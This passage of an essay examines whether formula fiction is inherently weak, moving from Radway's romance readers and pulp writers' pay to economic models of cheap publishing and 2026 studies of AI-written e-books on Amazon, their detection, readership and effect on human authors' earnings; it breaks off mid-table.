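The women expected the usual romance plot every time, and one of them, quoted in OnFiction's *Romantic Fiction* (2010), said the ending was always happy. But they didn't like every book that followed this plot. In their favourites, a hero who seems hard or indifferent becomes tender, the love is mutual, and sex expresses that love. Radway called the books they disliked failed romances. *Confluent Love and the Evolution of Ideal Intimacy* (2022) gives purely physical sex and sex that the heroine exchanged for financial support as two examples of what could go wrong. Radway thought such books were too close to the problems the women already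 faced as women.

Suppose two romances have the same plot: a widowed surgeon hires a gardener, quarrels with her, declares his love and marries her. In one, he gradually learns to look after her. In the other, he stays cold until the last chapter, and she accepts him because she is behind with the rent. Both books follow the formula, but Dot's customers would probably have loved the first and complained about the second. We therefore can't tell which kind a romance is just from knowing that it is formulaic, and the second step of the baseline argument fails as a general rule.

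Radway's sample was small and its members were much alike. Matthews (2014), in *Studying the Romance Reader, Then and Now*, notes that other scholars have criticised her for generalising from it, and that Radway herself told readers to treat her conclusions as hypotheses. Matthews adds that few of the women had met before the interviews. They can't have formed a common taste by talking to one another, but they all went to Dot for advice, so some of what they agreed on may have been her taste. These limits would be a serious problem for a claim about what all romance readers want, but they matter less here, because the second step fails if regular readers distinguish among formulaic books at all, even if they disagree about which ones are good.

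*Confluent Love* repeated the study in 2016 at a romance convention in San Francisco, surveying 65 women, interviewing 12 of them and reading 42 of their favourite novels. In at least 30 of the 42, the heroine helped the hero become more emotional, much as in the Smithton favourites. But the readers' standards had changed. The Smithton women disliked explicit sex scenes, while one of the 2016 readers said she was annoyed if a novel didn't have one in its first fifth, and often gave up on it.

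The same basic plot can therefore please one generation and disappoint another. This newer study is less useful for finding out what makes a romance good, because it analysed only favourites. If the romances these women disliked also had heroes who learned to show their feelings, that can't be what made the favourites better.

Adorno and Horkheimer had an answer to arguments from readers' preferences. They compared films to cars from Chrysler and General Motors, and said that connoisseurs who discuss their good and bad points only keep up the appearance of choice. Leavis could have replied that the Smithton women were ranking books by how well they satisfied a daydream. Both replies are serious, because a reader can prefer one romance to another even if neither is much good. Radway's evidence therefore doesn't show that the best romances are as good as the best novels of other kinds.

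But a critic who makes this reply has to say what is wrong with the best romances other than that they follow a formula. The fault might be flat prose or thin characters, but someone would have to read the books to find out. Radway thought the favourites encouraged women to see a man's coldness, or even cruelty, as a mask for tenderness. Like Orwell, she objected to what the stories teach, and her objection applies more strongly to the romances her readers loved than to the ones they thought had failed.

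### Formulaic and careless

People who make the baseline argument would have a much better case if they argued that cheap formula books were usually also careless, because their authors had to write so fast, and dropped the claim that formula is a fault in itself. The way these writers earned their living gives some support to the argument about carelessness.

Revision takes time. If the writer of Ida's story thinks of the rubber tubing only after trapping her, he has to go back and put a suitable piano in the opening scene. A writer in a hurry may leave the hole in the plot, or have a friend break down the door. Cook had a financial reason to hurry. At 16,000 words a week, a 40,000-word novel took him two and a half weeks and brought in $100, or $40 a week. Another week of revision would have cut that to less than $29 a week, and the publisher wouldn't have paid him more for a better book.

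Payment by the word also rewards padding. And if Leavis was right that readers fill in familiar scenes from memory, a formula can hide careless writing. The writer mentions a saloon or a moonlit terrace in a few words and the reader supplies the rest, so an editor may not notice that the writer has barely imagined the scene. On this view, a formula makes a weak book easier to sell but isn't what makes it weak.

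Hamilton's career shows how hard it is to judge a writer's quality by his speed. The Spectator (1962) reported that he wrote about 12,000 words in a morning, then went to concerts or walked his dog. Friedman gives an estimate of about 100 million words for his lifetime output. Orwell's complaint about padding is easy to believe at that pace, but Hamilton also created Billy Bunter. The Belgian novelist Georges Simenon often finished a detective novel in less than two weeks, and the Nobel Prize winner André Gide admired his work. Speed makes carelessness more likely, but some writers seem to write well without much revision.

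We don't have figures for how many cheap novels were carelessly written. To get them, someone would have to read a fair sample and count things like contradictions, abandoned subplots and passages that repeat what the reader already knows. Measuring how formulaic the books are wouldn't help, because a carefully written detective story and a careless one can have the same plot.

The revised argument is also harder to extend to AI. Cook skimped on revision because it took time and cost him money, but a language model can redraft a chapter in seconds. In *The Seductive Allure of Generative AI for Storytelling*, Matthew Jockers, who co-wrote *The Bestseller Code*, a study of patterns that successful novels share, calls AI fiction "competent but hollow", with smooth prose and emotional moments that come exactly when he expects them. That doesn't sound like the work of an overworked writer. Jockers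 was relying on his own experiments, some of them with very generic prompts, so his description may not fit novels whose authors revise the model's output.

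## What happens to quality when publishing gets cheaper?

Some economists who study books, music and films think readers usually gain from having more books, even if cheap ones are often careless, because nobody can tell in advance which works people will like. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, quote the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about Hollywood that "nobody knows anything". They add that, according to industry observers, only about a tenth of new films succeed commercially, and that the figures for books and music are similar.

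That sounds like Sturgeon's ninety per cent, but the economists draw a different conclusion from it. If publishers can't predict which tenth of books will succeed, cheaper publishing gives more books a chance to. Most of the extra books will fail, and readers can ignore them, but a few will be books that readers love and that publishers would once have turned down. On this view, what readers gain depends on how good the best new books are, not on the average.

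### More books, worse books

Reimers and Waldfogel use this model to work out how a large increase in new books affects readers. They define quality as a book's appeal to buyers and assume it follows a normal distribution, so most books are close to average and very good or very bad ones are rare. They consider three cases: more books of the same average quality, the same number of books but lower average quality, and more books of lower average quality.

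The table shows the three cases in an invented market. The market starts with 1,000 novels whose quality scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, meaning about two thirds fall between -1 and 1.

| Case | Novels | Average | 10th best | 100th best | Novels above 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.28 | 100 |
| More novels, same quality | 3,000 | 0 | 2.71 | 1.83 | 300 |
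| Same number, worse | 1,000 | -0.5 | 1.83 | 0.78 | 37 |
| More novels, worse on average | 3,000 | -0.5 | 2.21 | 1.33 | 112 |

The last row roughly matches what Reimers and Waldfogel found on Amazon after 2022. The 10th best of 1,000 novels is at the edge of the top 1%, which in a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The 10th best of 3,000 is at the edge of the top third of 1%, which begins 2.71 above the average. Since the average has dropped to -0.5, that novel scores 2.21, a little worse than before. The same calculation gives the 100th best novel a score of 1.83 - 0.5 = 1.33, a little better than before.

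The change comes at about the 60th novel. Someone who reads only the few most appealing novels of the year is slightly worse off, and someone who reads further down the list is better off. (Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this case with 200,000 books before and a million after, and give the 200th best as an example of a book that improves. On their figures it should get slightly worse, from 3.09 to 3.04, and the improvement should start at around the 740th.)

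Suppose we call every novel above 1.28 good and the rest weak. The share of weak novels rises from 90% to 96%, but the number of good ones also rises by 12. The baseline argument would be wrong about this market, because the share of weak novels hasn't stayed the same. But that would matter little to a reader who could easily find the good ones.

The example assumes that all readers agree on how good each novel is, that quality follows a bell curve, and that the later novels vary as much as the earlier ones. The 10th best gets worse because the example also assumes that all 3,000 later novels come from the worse distribution, including those by people who would have written anyway. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the later books may instead be a mixture of two groups. If the original 1,000 novels stay as good as they were and 2,000 newcomers average -0.75, the overall average is still -0.5,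 but the 10th best rises to 2.39 and the 100th best to 1.46. Adding books to an unchanged list can't lower the quality at any rank, so the top can decline only if established authors write worse books or stop writing.

The spread in quality matters just as much. If the 2,000 new novels had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, one would have to be eight standard deviations above their average to score 1.28. Practically none would be, so the new novels would add nothing to the top 100. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise this possibility in *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors about Reimers and Waldfogel's study. They wonder whether AI makes it easier to write a good-enough book but produces fewer outstanding ones by making books more alike.

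### The music precedent

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by 70% after 1999, as the internet changed how people got their music. Record companies warned that this would leave less money to invest in new work. But home recording and online distribution had made music much cheaper to release, and the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008.

Aguiar and Waldfogel wanted to know how much listeners gained from the additional music. The difficulty was to work out which songs would never have come out if costs had stayed high. They used American sales of digital songs in 2011:

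1. They predicted the appeal of each new song from things a record company could have known beforehand, such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the label. The predictions explained about a third of the variation in how the songs actually did.
2. They removed the two thirds of new songs with the lowest predictions, as if record companies had turned them down, and calculated how much listeners would lose.
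3. They repeated the calculation, but this time removed the two thirds that had actually sold worst. Those are the songs the companies would have turned down if they could see the future.

Listeners lost $10.09 million in the first calculation and $0.51 million in the second. The unpromising songs were worth almost 20 times as much as the unpopular ones because some unpromising songs became hits.

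The ratio depends heavily on how well companies can predict success. It drops to 13 with a more cautious forecasting model, and to less than eight if the predictions explain 43% of the variation in success. The gain is also small. Even counting all the extra songs released since 2000, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate a gain of about $43 million for 2011, a year when Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music. Without the new songs, listeners would have enjoyed others almost as much.

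Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, made similar calculations for films, books and television. The forecast explained 57% of the variation in success for films, 21% for books and 11% for television. Where success was harder to predict, the unpromising works were worth more relative to the unpopular ones: about four times as much for films, nearly nine times for books and nearly 13 times for television.

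The estimate for books is the roughest. Waldfogel had only *USA Today*'s weekly lists of the top 150 sellers, so he couldn't include books that failed. He also had to estimate sales from each book's position on the list and assume how many of the bestsellers would have existed without digital publishing.

These results may be too optimistic for formula fiction. Publishers used formulas, house names and series partly to make sales more predictable. The more predictable a book's success is, the less readers gain when books that publishers would have rejected get published. The 300th story in a detective series will probably sell about as well as the 299th. Nobody seems to have calculated the gain separately for series romances or detective booklets, so we don't know how much smaller it would be.

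### Self-publishing on Amazon

Before AI, self-publishing provided a test of the model for books. From about 2008, authors could publish e-books for Amazon's Kindle reader without an editor's approval or the cost of printing. *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas* (Peukert and Reimers, 2018) reports that the number of new books almost doubled after self-publishing platforms appeared.

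In *Storming the gatekeepers*, Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), who later studied AI books, found that the number of self-published works had grown by almost 300% since 2006 and had overtaken the number from traditional publishers. Books that began as self-published first reached the bestseller lists in 2011. By 2013 they made up a tenth of both bestseller listings and estimated copies sold, and almost a third in romance. Waldfogel's 2022 chapter gives a higher share for romance, over 40% of bestsellers in 2012.

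Publishers had rejected many self-published books, or would have. strategy+business' *Why the Digital Era Is a Boon for Pop Culture*, a review of a book by Waldfogel, gives *The Martian* and *Still Alice* as examples of good novels that their authors self-published because the industry didn't want them. But Waldfogel told Knowledge at Wharton that most self-published books are "big losers".

Readers' gain is harder to estimate. Waldfogel estimates that books made possible by digital publishing accounted for about 10% of bestseller sales in 2016, and applies that share to all American book sales to get $2.6 billion. But that figure measures spending, and most of those readers would have bought something else if the books hadn't existed. They gained only as much as they valued the book they read over the one they would have read instead. The music study's figures are much smaller partly because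 they account for this.

Most of the successful self-published books were cheap genre fiction, like the dime novels. Jane Friedman's *Self publishing a significant but separate book market* summarises the research firm Enders's analysis of bestselling e-books. Romance and erotica made up 65% of the self-published titles, and science fiction and fantasy another 22%. The self-published e-books cost $2.41 on average, compared with $9.10 for those from the five biggest publishers. The analyst described readers of the self-published books as people who read a lot and cared more about price than reputation.

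When publishing became cheaper, critics' favourites hardly changed. Waldfogel checked the *New York Times* list of notable books and told The Verge that none had started as self-published. He concluded that self-publishing was displacing "the usual mass-market stuff" rather than more literary reading. The list is a limited test, because newspapers rarely review self-published books and critics can't pick books they haven't been sent. Still, the result fits the sales figures, in which the extra successes came mostly in the genres that had always supplied cheap fiction.

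Some authors were already publishing very quickly. In an earlier version of their AI study, Reimers and Waldfogel counted every e-book released in eight of Amazon's subcategories, including fantasy, mysteries with women detectives and American travel. Between 2015 and 2022, the tenth most prolific author released about 20 books a year, twice Lester Dent's average for novels, though some of the Amazon books may have been very short.

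### Paying by the page

Amazon's Kindle Unlimited service gave authors new reasons to favor quantity. It opened in 2014 with 600,000 titles and had about a million by 2018. Amazon pays authors from a monthly fund whose size it sets, so anyone who finds a way to collect more leaves less for everyone else.

At first, an author earned a flat amount each time a borrower read the first tenth of a book. A 30-page story paid as much as a 400-page novel, and some authors cut their novels into short instalments. In July 2015 Amazon began paying by the number of pages read, which made it profitable to lengthen books.

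Some sellers, many of them in romance, filled their e-books with extra material, such as novels they had already published or machine translations of the same text. Authors called this book stuffing. A link near the beginning might offer a bonus story or a prize at the end. Amazon's system at first recorded the furthest point a reader reached, not which pages they had viewed, so one tap on the link could earn payment for everything in between. At about half a cent a page, a 300-page novel read to the end earned $1.50, while a file at Amazon's limit of 3,000 pages could earn $15. In 2018 Amazon told authors to keep bonus material to about a tenth of a book.

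William Wallace Cook had a similar reason to pad his stories when publishers paid him by the word, but an editor had to accept the padding before Cook got any money. Kindle Unlimited sellers only had to get past software. The stuffed books are also a problem for economists who measure quality by use. Amazon then counted skipped pages as read, so a stuffed file that a reader skipped through in a second could look ten times as good as a novel that someone had stayed up all night to finish. Reimers and Waldfogel avoid this problem by using the number of customer ratings.

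### The cost of finding a good book

The random-draw model treats bad books as harmless, since nobody has to read them. This is built into the mathematics. In the simplest version that Reimers and Waldfogel describe, the value of all the available books to a reader is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where δ is the quality of a book and Σ means adding up e^δ for every book. A book of quality 2 counts for about seven times as much as a book of quality 0, so the good books matter most. In the worked example, the value rises from about 7.4 to 8.0 when 3,000 worse novels replace the original 1,000.

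But e^δ is always positive, so every extra book raises the total, however bad it is. If someone added a million novels of quality -5 to the original 1,000, the value would rise to 9.0, a bigger gain than in the worked example, even though all the new novels would be far worse than any of the old ones. This odd result comes from assuming that readers' tastes differ at random, so that each reader would love some novel among the million, and that finding it takes no effort. For their estimates, Reimers and Waldfogel use a version that treats books as closer substitutes, which makes the effect smaller, but an extra book still can't lower the value.

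Searching takes time. Suppose a reader in the worked example opens novels at random and spends ten minutes on each until she finds one that scores above 1.28. With 100 good novels in 1,000, she needs ten tries on average, or an hour and 40 minutes. With 112 in 3,000, she needs about 27 tries, or four and a half hours, which is almost three times as long even though there are more good novels.

Hviid, Jacques and Izquierdo Sanches argue that e-books have changed the likely problem in the book market from too few books coming out to buyers not being able to tell which are good. Pulp magazines paid editors to turn away most of what writers sent in. When anyone can publish, readers do more of the sorting themselves.

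Most people use reviews, rankings and recommendations, or keep buying the same author, rather than choosing at random. Janice Radway's romance readers relied on Dot's recommendations. Aguiar and Waldfogel point out that new artists and independent labels have won a growing share of bestselling music, so listeners must be able to find at least some of the good songs among the extra releases. That is fair evidence that the system for finding music hadn't broken down, but it covers only the songs people found. In the sales figures, good songs that nobody noticed would look the same as bad ones. It is also much quicker to try a three-minute song than a novel.

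Benzell and Fradkin point out that people often choose a book because others are reading it, so two equally good books can sell very differently. If the time people spend reading is also fixed, some of the extra hits may have been lucky and taken readers from books that were just as good. The arrival of self-published novels on the bestseller lists shows that editors had misjudged what would sell, but it doesn't show how much better those novels were than the ones they replaced.

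### What happens to authors' pay

The model also leaves out authors. When the number of books grows faster than readers' spending, the average book earns less, an effect known as dilution. If readers in the invented market spent $1 million on 1,000 novels and then $1.2 million on 3,000, average revenue would fall from $1,000 a novel to $400, even though authors as a group would earn more.

American data from before AI show a similar pattern. Waldfogel found that the number of people who gave their occupation as writer or author rose from under 200,000 in 2000 to over 300,000 in 2016. Their total earnings rose, but their average earnings fell. Tax records show that the average inflation-adjusted income of self-employed people across the creative industries fell from $30,000 in 1997 to about $24,000 in 2009, then stayed there until 2016.

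This doesn't necessarily mean that established writers were paid less. In the creative occupations Waldfogel examined, earnings held steady in the middle and at the top but fell sharply at the bottom. He thinks the most likely explanation is that many newcomers earned very little, which would lower the average even if nobody else earned less. Some authors clearly benefited. Larson (2024) reports in *Love in the Time of Self-Publishing* that romance writers' median income rose by 73% while other authors' fell by 40%. Peukert and Reimers examined more than 90,000 deals between authors and publishers from 2002 to 2015 and found that authors got better terms once they could self-publish.

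Authors' pay matters to readers too, because it affects who keeps writing. In the version of the worked example where weaker newcomers add 2,000 novels to the original 1,000, the best books improve only because the established authors keep writing. If diluted pay made the 20 best of them quit, the 10th best novel would score about 2.0, compared with 2.33 before the newcomers arrived.

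## How many new books contain AI text, and has the proportion of little-read books changed?

Testing these predictions on AI-written books requires identifying which books contain AI text. In 2026 two teams ran the same detection program on large samples of books from Amazon. Reimers and Waldfogel studied how many readers e-books of every kind attracted. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied what happened to the earnings of self-published genre fiction without AI text.

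### New e-books on Amazon

Between 80,000 and 100,000 new e-books came out on Amazon each month in 2020 and early 2021, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's study. The number had risen to about 120,000 by late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to about 300,000 by late 2025.

The first version of the study, from January 2026, counted books and their ratings but didn't test any of the text. For the May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through the detector. They counted a book as containing AI text if the detector didn't classify the whole preview as human. The last two columns of the table show each year's releases multiplied by the shares they found.

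| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | With AI text | Without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23.1% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 33.6% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 52.7% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

A detector found AI text in 53% of the e-books released in 2025, but the number without it was still 13% higher than in 2022. A rough estimate that doesn't use a detector is similar. If AI accounts for all the growth in releases since 2022, AI books made up 58% of releases in 2025.

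The 53% figure covers 30 categories of books, most of them non-fiction. Travel grew fastest, with nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. It also had the highest share of AI text, while romance, mystery, science fiction and general fiction were all among the eight categories with the lowest.

Far fewer people read the books with AI text, judging by the number of customer ratings, which tracks sales fairly well. Books with AI text are expected to receive about 61% fewer ratings over six years than other books of the same age and category. Their average rating was also slightly lower, at 4.22 stars compared with 4.46 for the other books.

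Most of the gap in readership comes from differences in which authors use AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started publishing after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for authors who had published before. Among the established authors, the least successful were the most likely to use it. In the eight subcategories where Reimers and Waldfogel could follow individual authors, books with AI text had 89% fewer ratings than books without it in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. When they compared books by the same author, the gap was 35% in 2023 and 29% in 2025. They attribute the narrowing to better models, because authors who had already published several AI books did not clearly do better than beginners.

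The May revision also replaced Reimers and Waldfogel's January projection that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. Using AI detection, they compared all the new books of 2025 with only the human-written ones and estimated a gain of 7%, with a range of 3% to 10% depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. The latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain modest and changes "Quality" in the title to "Usage". The new title is more accurate because the number of ratings indicates how many people read a book, not how good it is.

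### How the detector works and how often it is wrong

Both teams used Pangram, a commercial program trained on human and AI writing that divides a text into passages and labels each one. Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained the full text of every novel, removed material such as copyright pages and author biographies, and ran the rest through Pangram chapter by chapter. A novel's score is the percentage of its passages with any label other than "Human Written".

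If Pangram flags 30 of a novel's 200 passages, the novel scores 15%, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call light AI text. If it flags 60, the novel scores 30%, which they call substantial AI text because it is above 25%.

In Pangram's own tests on 566,745 texts, the version of its detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used labeled 0.04% of human texts as AI and 0.14% of AI texts as human. In an independent study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared four detectors and found that only Pangram could keep false positives (human texts labeled as AI) to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

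Reimers and Waldfogel's results provide another check on the detector, this time with the kind of books that matter here. They ran it on nearly 10,000 books from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have written a book with AI, and it flagged almost none.

Even a very low error rate matters when a program tests hundreds of passages in each book. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human passages at random, a human-written novel with 200 passages would have about an 8% chance (1 - 0.9996²⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. Some of the novels with light AI text may therefore contain none. A human-written novel would need more than 50 false flags to end up in the substantial group. That is practically impossible if the mistakes are random, but it could happen to an author whose style resembles a chatbot's. The figures for substantial AI text are still safer to use than those for light AI text.

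The score also can't show how an author used AI. The detector may flag a chapter that a novelist wrote and then had a chatbot rewrite, but the score should be zero if a chatbot invented the plot and a person wrote every sentence.

These weaknesses matter less for counting books than for accusing an author, because a few mistakes in 10,000 hardly affect a statistic but each could end a career. At the company's error rate, a publisher that screened 10,000 human manuscripts would wrongly suspect four authors, and it would wrongly suspect 50 if the rate were 0.5%.

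*Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Jane Friedman, 2026) describes an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram and became suspicious. The author produced 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans, but they didn't clear her. Friedman points out that a writer can use AI throughout revision, so a long series of drafts doesn't prove that a person wrote them.

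Mia Ballard denies using AI to write *Shy Girl* and blames the acquaintance who edited it. Hachette told the *New York Times* that it had carried out a long and thorough review, but it has made no definitive statement about the accusations, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). A detector couldn't show whether Ballard or her editor had used a chatbot, because the text would be the same either way.

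### Half of new books, or a fifth?

Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in 20% of the novels they examined, while Reimers and Waldfogel's figure is more than half. The two teams counted different things, so these figures don't necessarily conflict.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | E-books of all kinds | Self-published genre fiction with some sales activity |
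| Released | 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text tested | A 1,000-word preview | The whole book |
| What counts | Any AI text | AI text in more than 25% of passages |
| Share | 52.7% | 20.0% |

The threshold explains much of the difference. While 20% of the novels had substantial AI text, another 17.1% had light AI text, so 37.1% had at least some. A stricter threshold of 50% would lower the substantial share from 20% to 15%. The dates explain much of the rest, because AI text became more common every year. Among the novels released in 2025, 28.6% had substantial AI text and 18% had light AI text, 46.6% in total.

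The two studies' results are similar when compared using the same threshold and dates. For 2025, the shares of books with any AI text are 53% and 47%. For the whole period, Reimers and Waldfogel's yearly figures average 40%, compared with 37% for the novels.

The agreement is partly luck, because the remaining differences have opposite effects. A preview misses AI text that appears only later in a book, which lowers Reimers and Waldfogel's share, but including non-fiction raises it. Chakrabarty and colleagues also left out titles that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million sellers. If AI books were especially common among those, as seems likely, the share among all new genre novels is higher than they found.

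### Has the proportion of little-read books risen?

If the baseline argument is right, AI will change who or what writes the weak books, but not the proportion of books that are weak. Neither study measured weakness directly, but readership figures can partly test this. Suppose people publish 100 novels a year and 80 of them have few readers. The table shows what could happen once AI is also used to write novels.

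| What AI does | Novels | Little-read novels | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Adds 200 novels, of which 190 are little read | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Adds 200 novels, of which 160 are little read | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Replaces 50 little-read human novels with 50 little-read AI novels | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The proportion of little-read novels stays at 80% if AI novels are as likely to be little read as human ones, or if each little-read AI novel replaces a little-read human one. If AI only adds novels, the proportion rises by AI's share of all novels multiplied by the gap between the AI and human rates. In the example where the proportion rises to 90%, AI novels make up two thirds of the total and are 15 percentage points more likely to be little read, so the rise is 2/3 × 15, or 10 points.

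Reimers and Waldfogel's results fit that example best. The number of books without AI text held steady, so AI books added to the total instead of replacing human books. The AI books also had far fewer readers, while the human books kept about as many as before.

The study set no cut-off for "little read", so it gives no percentages for before and after. It did compare books in the same relative position in different years, and their readership fell after 2022. If the book with more ratings than 80% of the others now gets fewer ratings than the book in that position did in 2021, then more than 80% of books now fall below the 2021 level. The proportion of little-read books has therefore gone up, at least among e-books as a whole.

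The evidence for genre fiction is weaker. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided their novels into tiers by early sales, comparing each novel only with others of the same genre from the same three months. Their figures imply that 59% of the novels with substantial AI text were in the lower half, compared with 47% of those with no AI text. About 6% of the first group reached the top tenth, compared with 12% of the second. So AI novels sell poorly more often than human ones, but the difference is smaller than the gap in ratings suggests.

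Those figures leave out most of the little-read books, because Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded them before drawing their sample. All but 34 of the 14,419 novels sold at least one copy in their first three months, and half brought in more than $5,000. Someone would have to test a random selection of the excluded titles to find out how many contain AI text.

### Do AI books replace human ones?

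Coral Hart published more than 200 AI romances in 2025. Before AI, she wrote up to a dozen novels a year, according to Newser's *With AI, Romance Novelist's Books Are Done in 45 Minutes* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, she had published 370 AI romances in 20 months, or about 18 a month. That is three times as many as Elisabeth von Aspern's contract for *Tom Shark* booklets required, and von Aspern's stories were much shorter.

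Hart defends her methods. She told the news agency AFP that the "books are selling" and that nobody had asked about her creative process in the previous 16 years, according to *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (Wilkins, 2026). She uses several chatbots because each is bad at something. She says ChatGPT, for example, is "really good at dialogue, terrible at prose".

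AI also replaces some human work. Hart told *The Guardian* that she knows authors who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters, and that Amazon's algorithm favours anyone who can publish at least once a month (Slashdot, *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026). If one of those authors replaced the ghostwriters with a chatbot and kept to the same schedule, the number of books wouldn't change, and the baseline argument would be right for that author.

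Chakrabarty and colleagues' figures suggest that authors who were already publishing may commonly keep the same pace after they start using AI. In their sample, 374 pen names had at least one novel before their first with substantial AI text. These pen names released an average of 0.314 sampled novels a month before that book and 0.308 afterwards. For another 450 pen names, the first novel in the sample already had substantial AI text. Hart is therefore not typical of authors who use AI. Many of the extra books come from newcomers who publish only a few each.

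Of the 385 pen names that went on to publish more novels with substantial AI text, three quarters began publishing faster, and a few released dozens of books a year. All these figures are uncertain because one author can use many pen names (Hart has used more than twenty) and because the sample includes only some of each author's books.

Amazon limits how many books an author can upload, but the limit is too high to make much difference. In *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports a limit of three titles a day, or more than 1,000 a year. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, reports a limit of ten a week, or 520 a year, and mentions a man who tries to reach it with books written entirely by ChatGPT. He had 445 on sale, some of which hadn't sold a single copy. At about four books a week, Hart is well below either limit.

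Authors must tell Amazon if AI generated any of the text, images or translations in a book, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to tell Amazon if they used AI only for assistance. Amazon doesn't publish the answers, so the rule doesn't help shoppers. None of the 14,419 novels came with a notice to readers about whether it contained AI text. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," the publisher Elizabeth Ann West says in The Decoder, which also reports that Hart hides her use of AI under her current pen names.

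If West is right, AI books owe some of their success to readers not knowing what they are buying. An Amazon spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company removes books that break its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not". A dull AI novel doesn't necessarily break them if its author has correctly reported the use of AI.

### The gap is closing

AI novels are catching up with human ones in earnings. In 2023, a novel with substantial AI text earned 24 cents in its first months for every dollar earned by a novel with none. By 2025, that had risen to 59 cents. The top-selling AI novel in the sample sold 80,431 copies in a year, for $643,000. One pen name made $1.7 million in a year from eight titles.

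Novels with substantial AI text accounted for 0.2% of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the spring of 2026. They also held 23% of the top 25 places in their genres by then. (These are places among the sampled books, not in Amazon's own charts.)

If AI books eventually fail no more often than human ones, the proportion of little-read books will return to its old level, as the baseline argument predicts. This hadn't happened by 2025, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's figures. The readership gap had narrowed since 2023, but AI's share of new books had more than doubled, so AI books lowered average readership more than before. Even if the gap closed, readers would still have two or three times as many books to choose from.

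### Are human authors earning less?

Chakrabarty and colleagues' main claim is about dilution, or falling earnings per book. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels released in their sample grew 38-fold and the number selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. News reports have repeated these figures widely, and sometimes wrongly. For example, Holloway writes in *News Summary* that titles increased by almost 20 percent and sales by less than 10 percent.

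Some of the increase comes from how the researchers assembled the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. At the end of March 2023 it held three months of releases, and three years later it held 39 months. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold.

Revenue per book would also have fallen. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later quarter. Total revenue in the first quarter is $100,000. In the thirteenth, the 100 new novels earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $120,000, for a total of $220,000. The number of novels on sale has grown 13-fold but revenue only 2.2-fold, so the average novel earns $169. This drop involves no dilution, because each new novel still earns $1,000 in its first quarter.

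The researchers' other comparison avoids this problem by giving older and newer books the same amount of time to sell. They added up what readers spent on each novel before its release and in the 90 days after. The table shows the average spending per novel, among novels that sold at least one copy.

| Released | No AI text | Light AI text | Substantial AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $23,877 | $16,911 | $5,776 |
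| 2024 | $24,316 | $20,182 | $11,135 |
| 2025 | $19,739 | $19,218 | $11,576 |
| January to March 2026 | $15,524 | $11,590 | $11,487 |

Average earnings across all the novels fell by $2,822 between 2023 and 2025. This drop is weak evidence of dilution, because the growing share of low-earning AI books would have lowered the average by about $2,700 even if each group's average had stayed at its 2023 level. Novels with no AI text earned 17% less over the same period, which is better evidence.

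Those novels sold 27% fewer copies on average, while the average price per copy rose from $4.52 to $5.14, so lower prices don't explain the drop in authors' earnings. Median earnings fell by only 5%, from $6,640 to $6,334, which means most of the loss was among the better sellers. Average earnings still fall by 16% when the highest and lowest 1% are capped, so a few missing hits don't fully explain the decline.

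AI books that Pangram missed probably don't explain the fall. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated that such books would have to make up a third of the supposedly human novels of 2025 if they earned as much as other AI novels, and 17% even if they earned nothing. To miss that many, Pangram would have to be far less accurate than any test has suggested.

It is harder to show that AI caused the fall. The sample has no novels from before 2023, so we can't tell whether earnings were already falling or whether 2023 was an unusually good year. Human novels earned slightly more in 2024 than in 2023, even though AI books were spreading. Some of the extra competition also came from human writers, since Reimers and Waldfogel's figures show about 8% more e-books without AI text in 2025 than in 2023.

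Differences between genres make AI a more likely cause. Earnings of novels with no AI text fell in seven of the eight genre groups. They rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. The table compares these changes with the share of top 25 places held by novels with substantial AI text in early 2026.

| Genre group | AI share of top 25 places | Change in earnings of novels with no AI text, 2023 to 2025 |
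|---|---|---|
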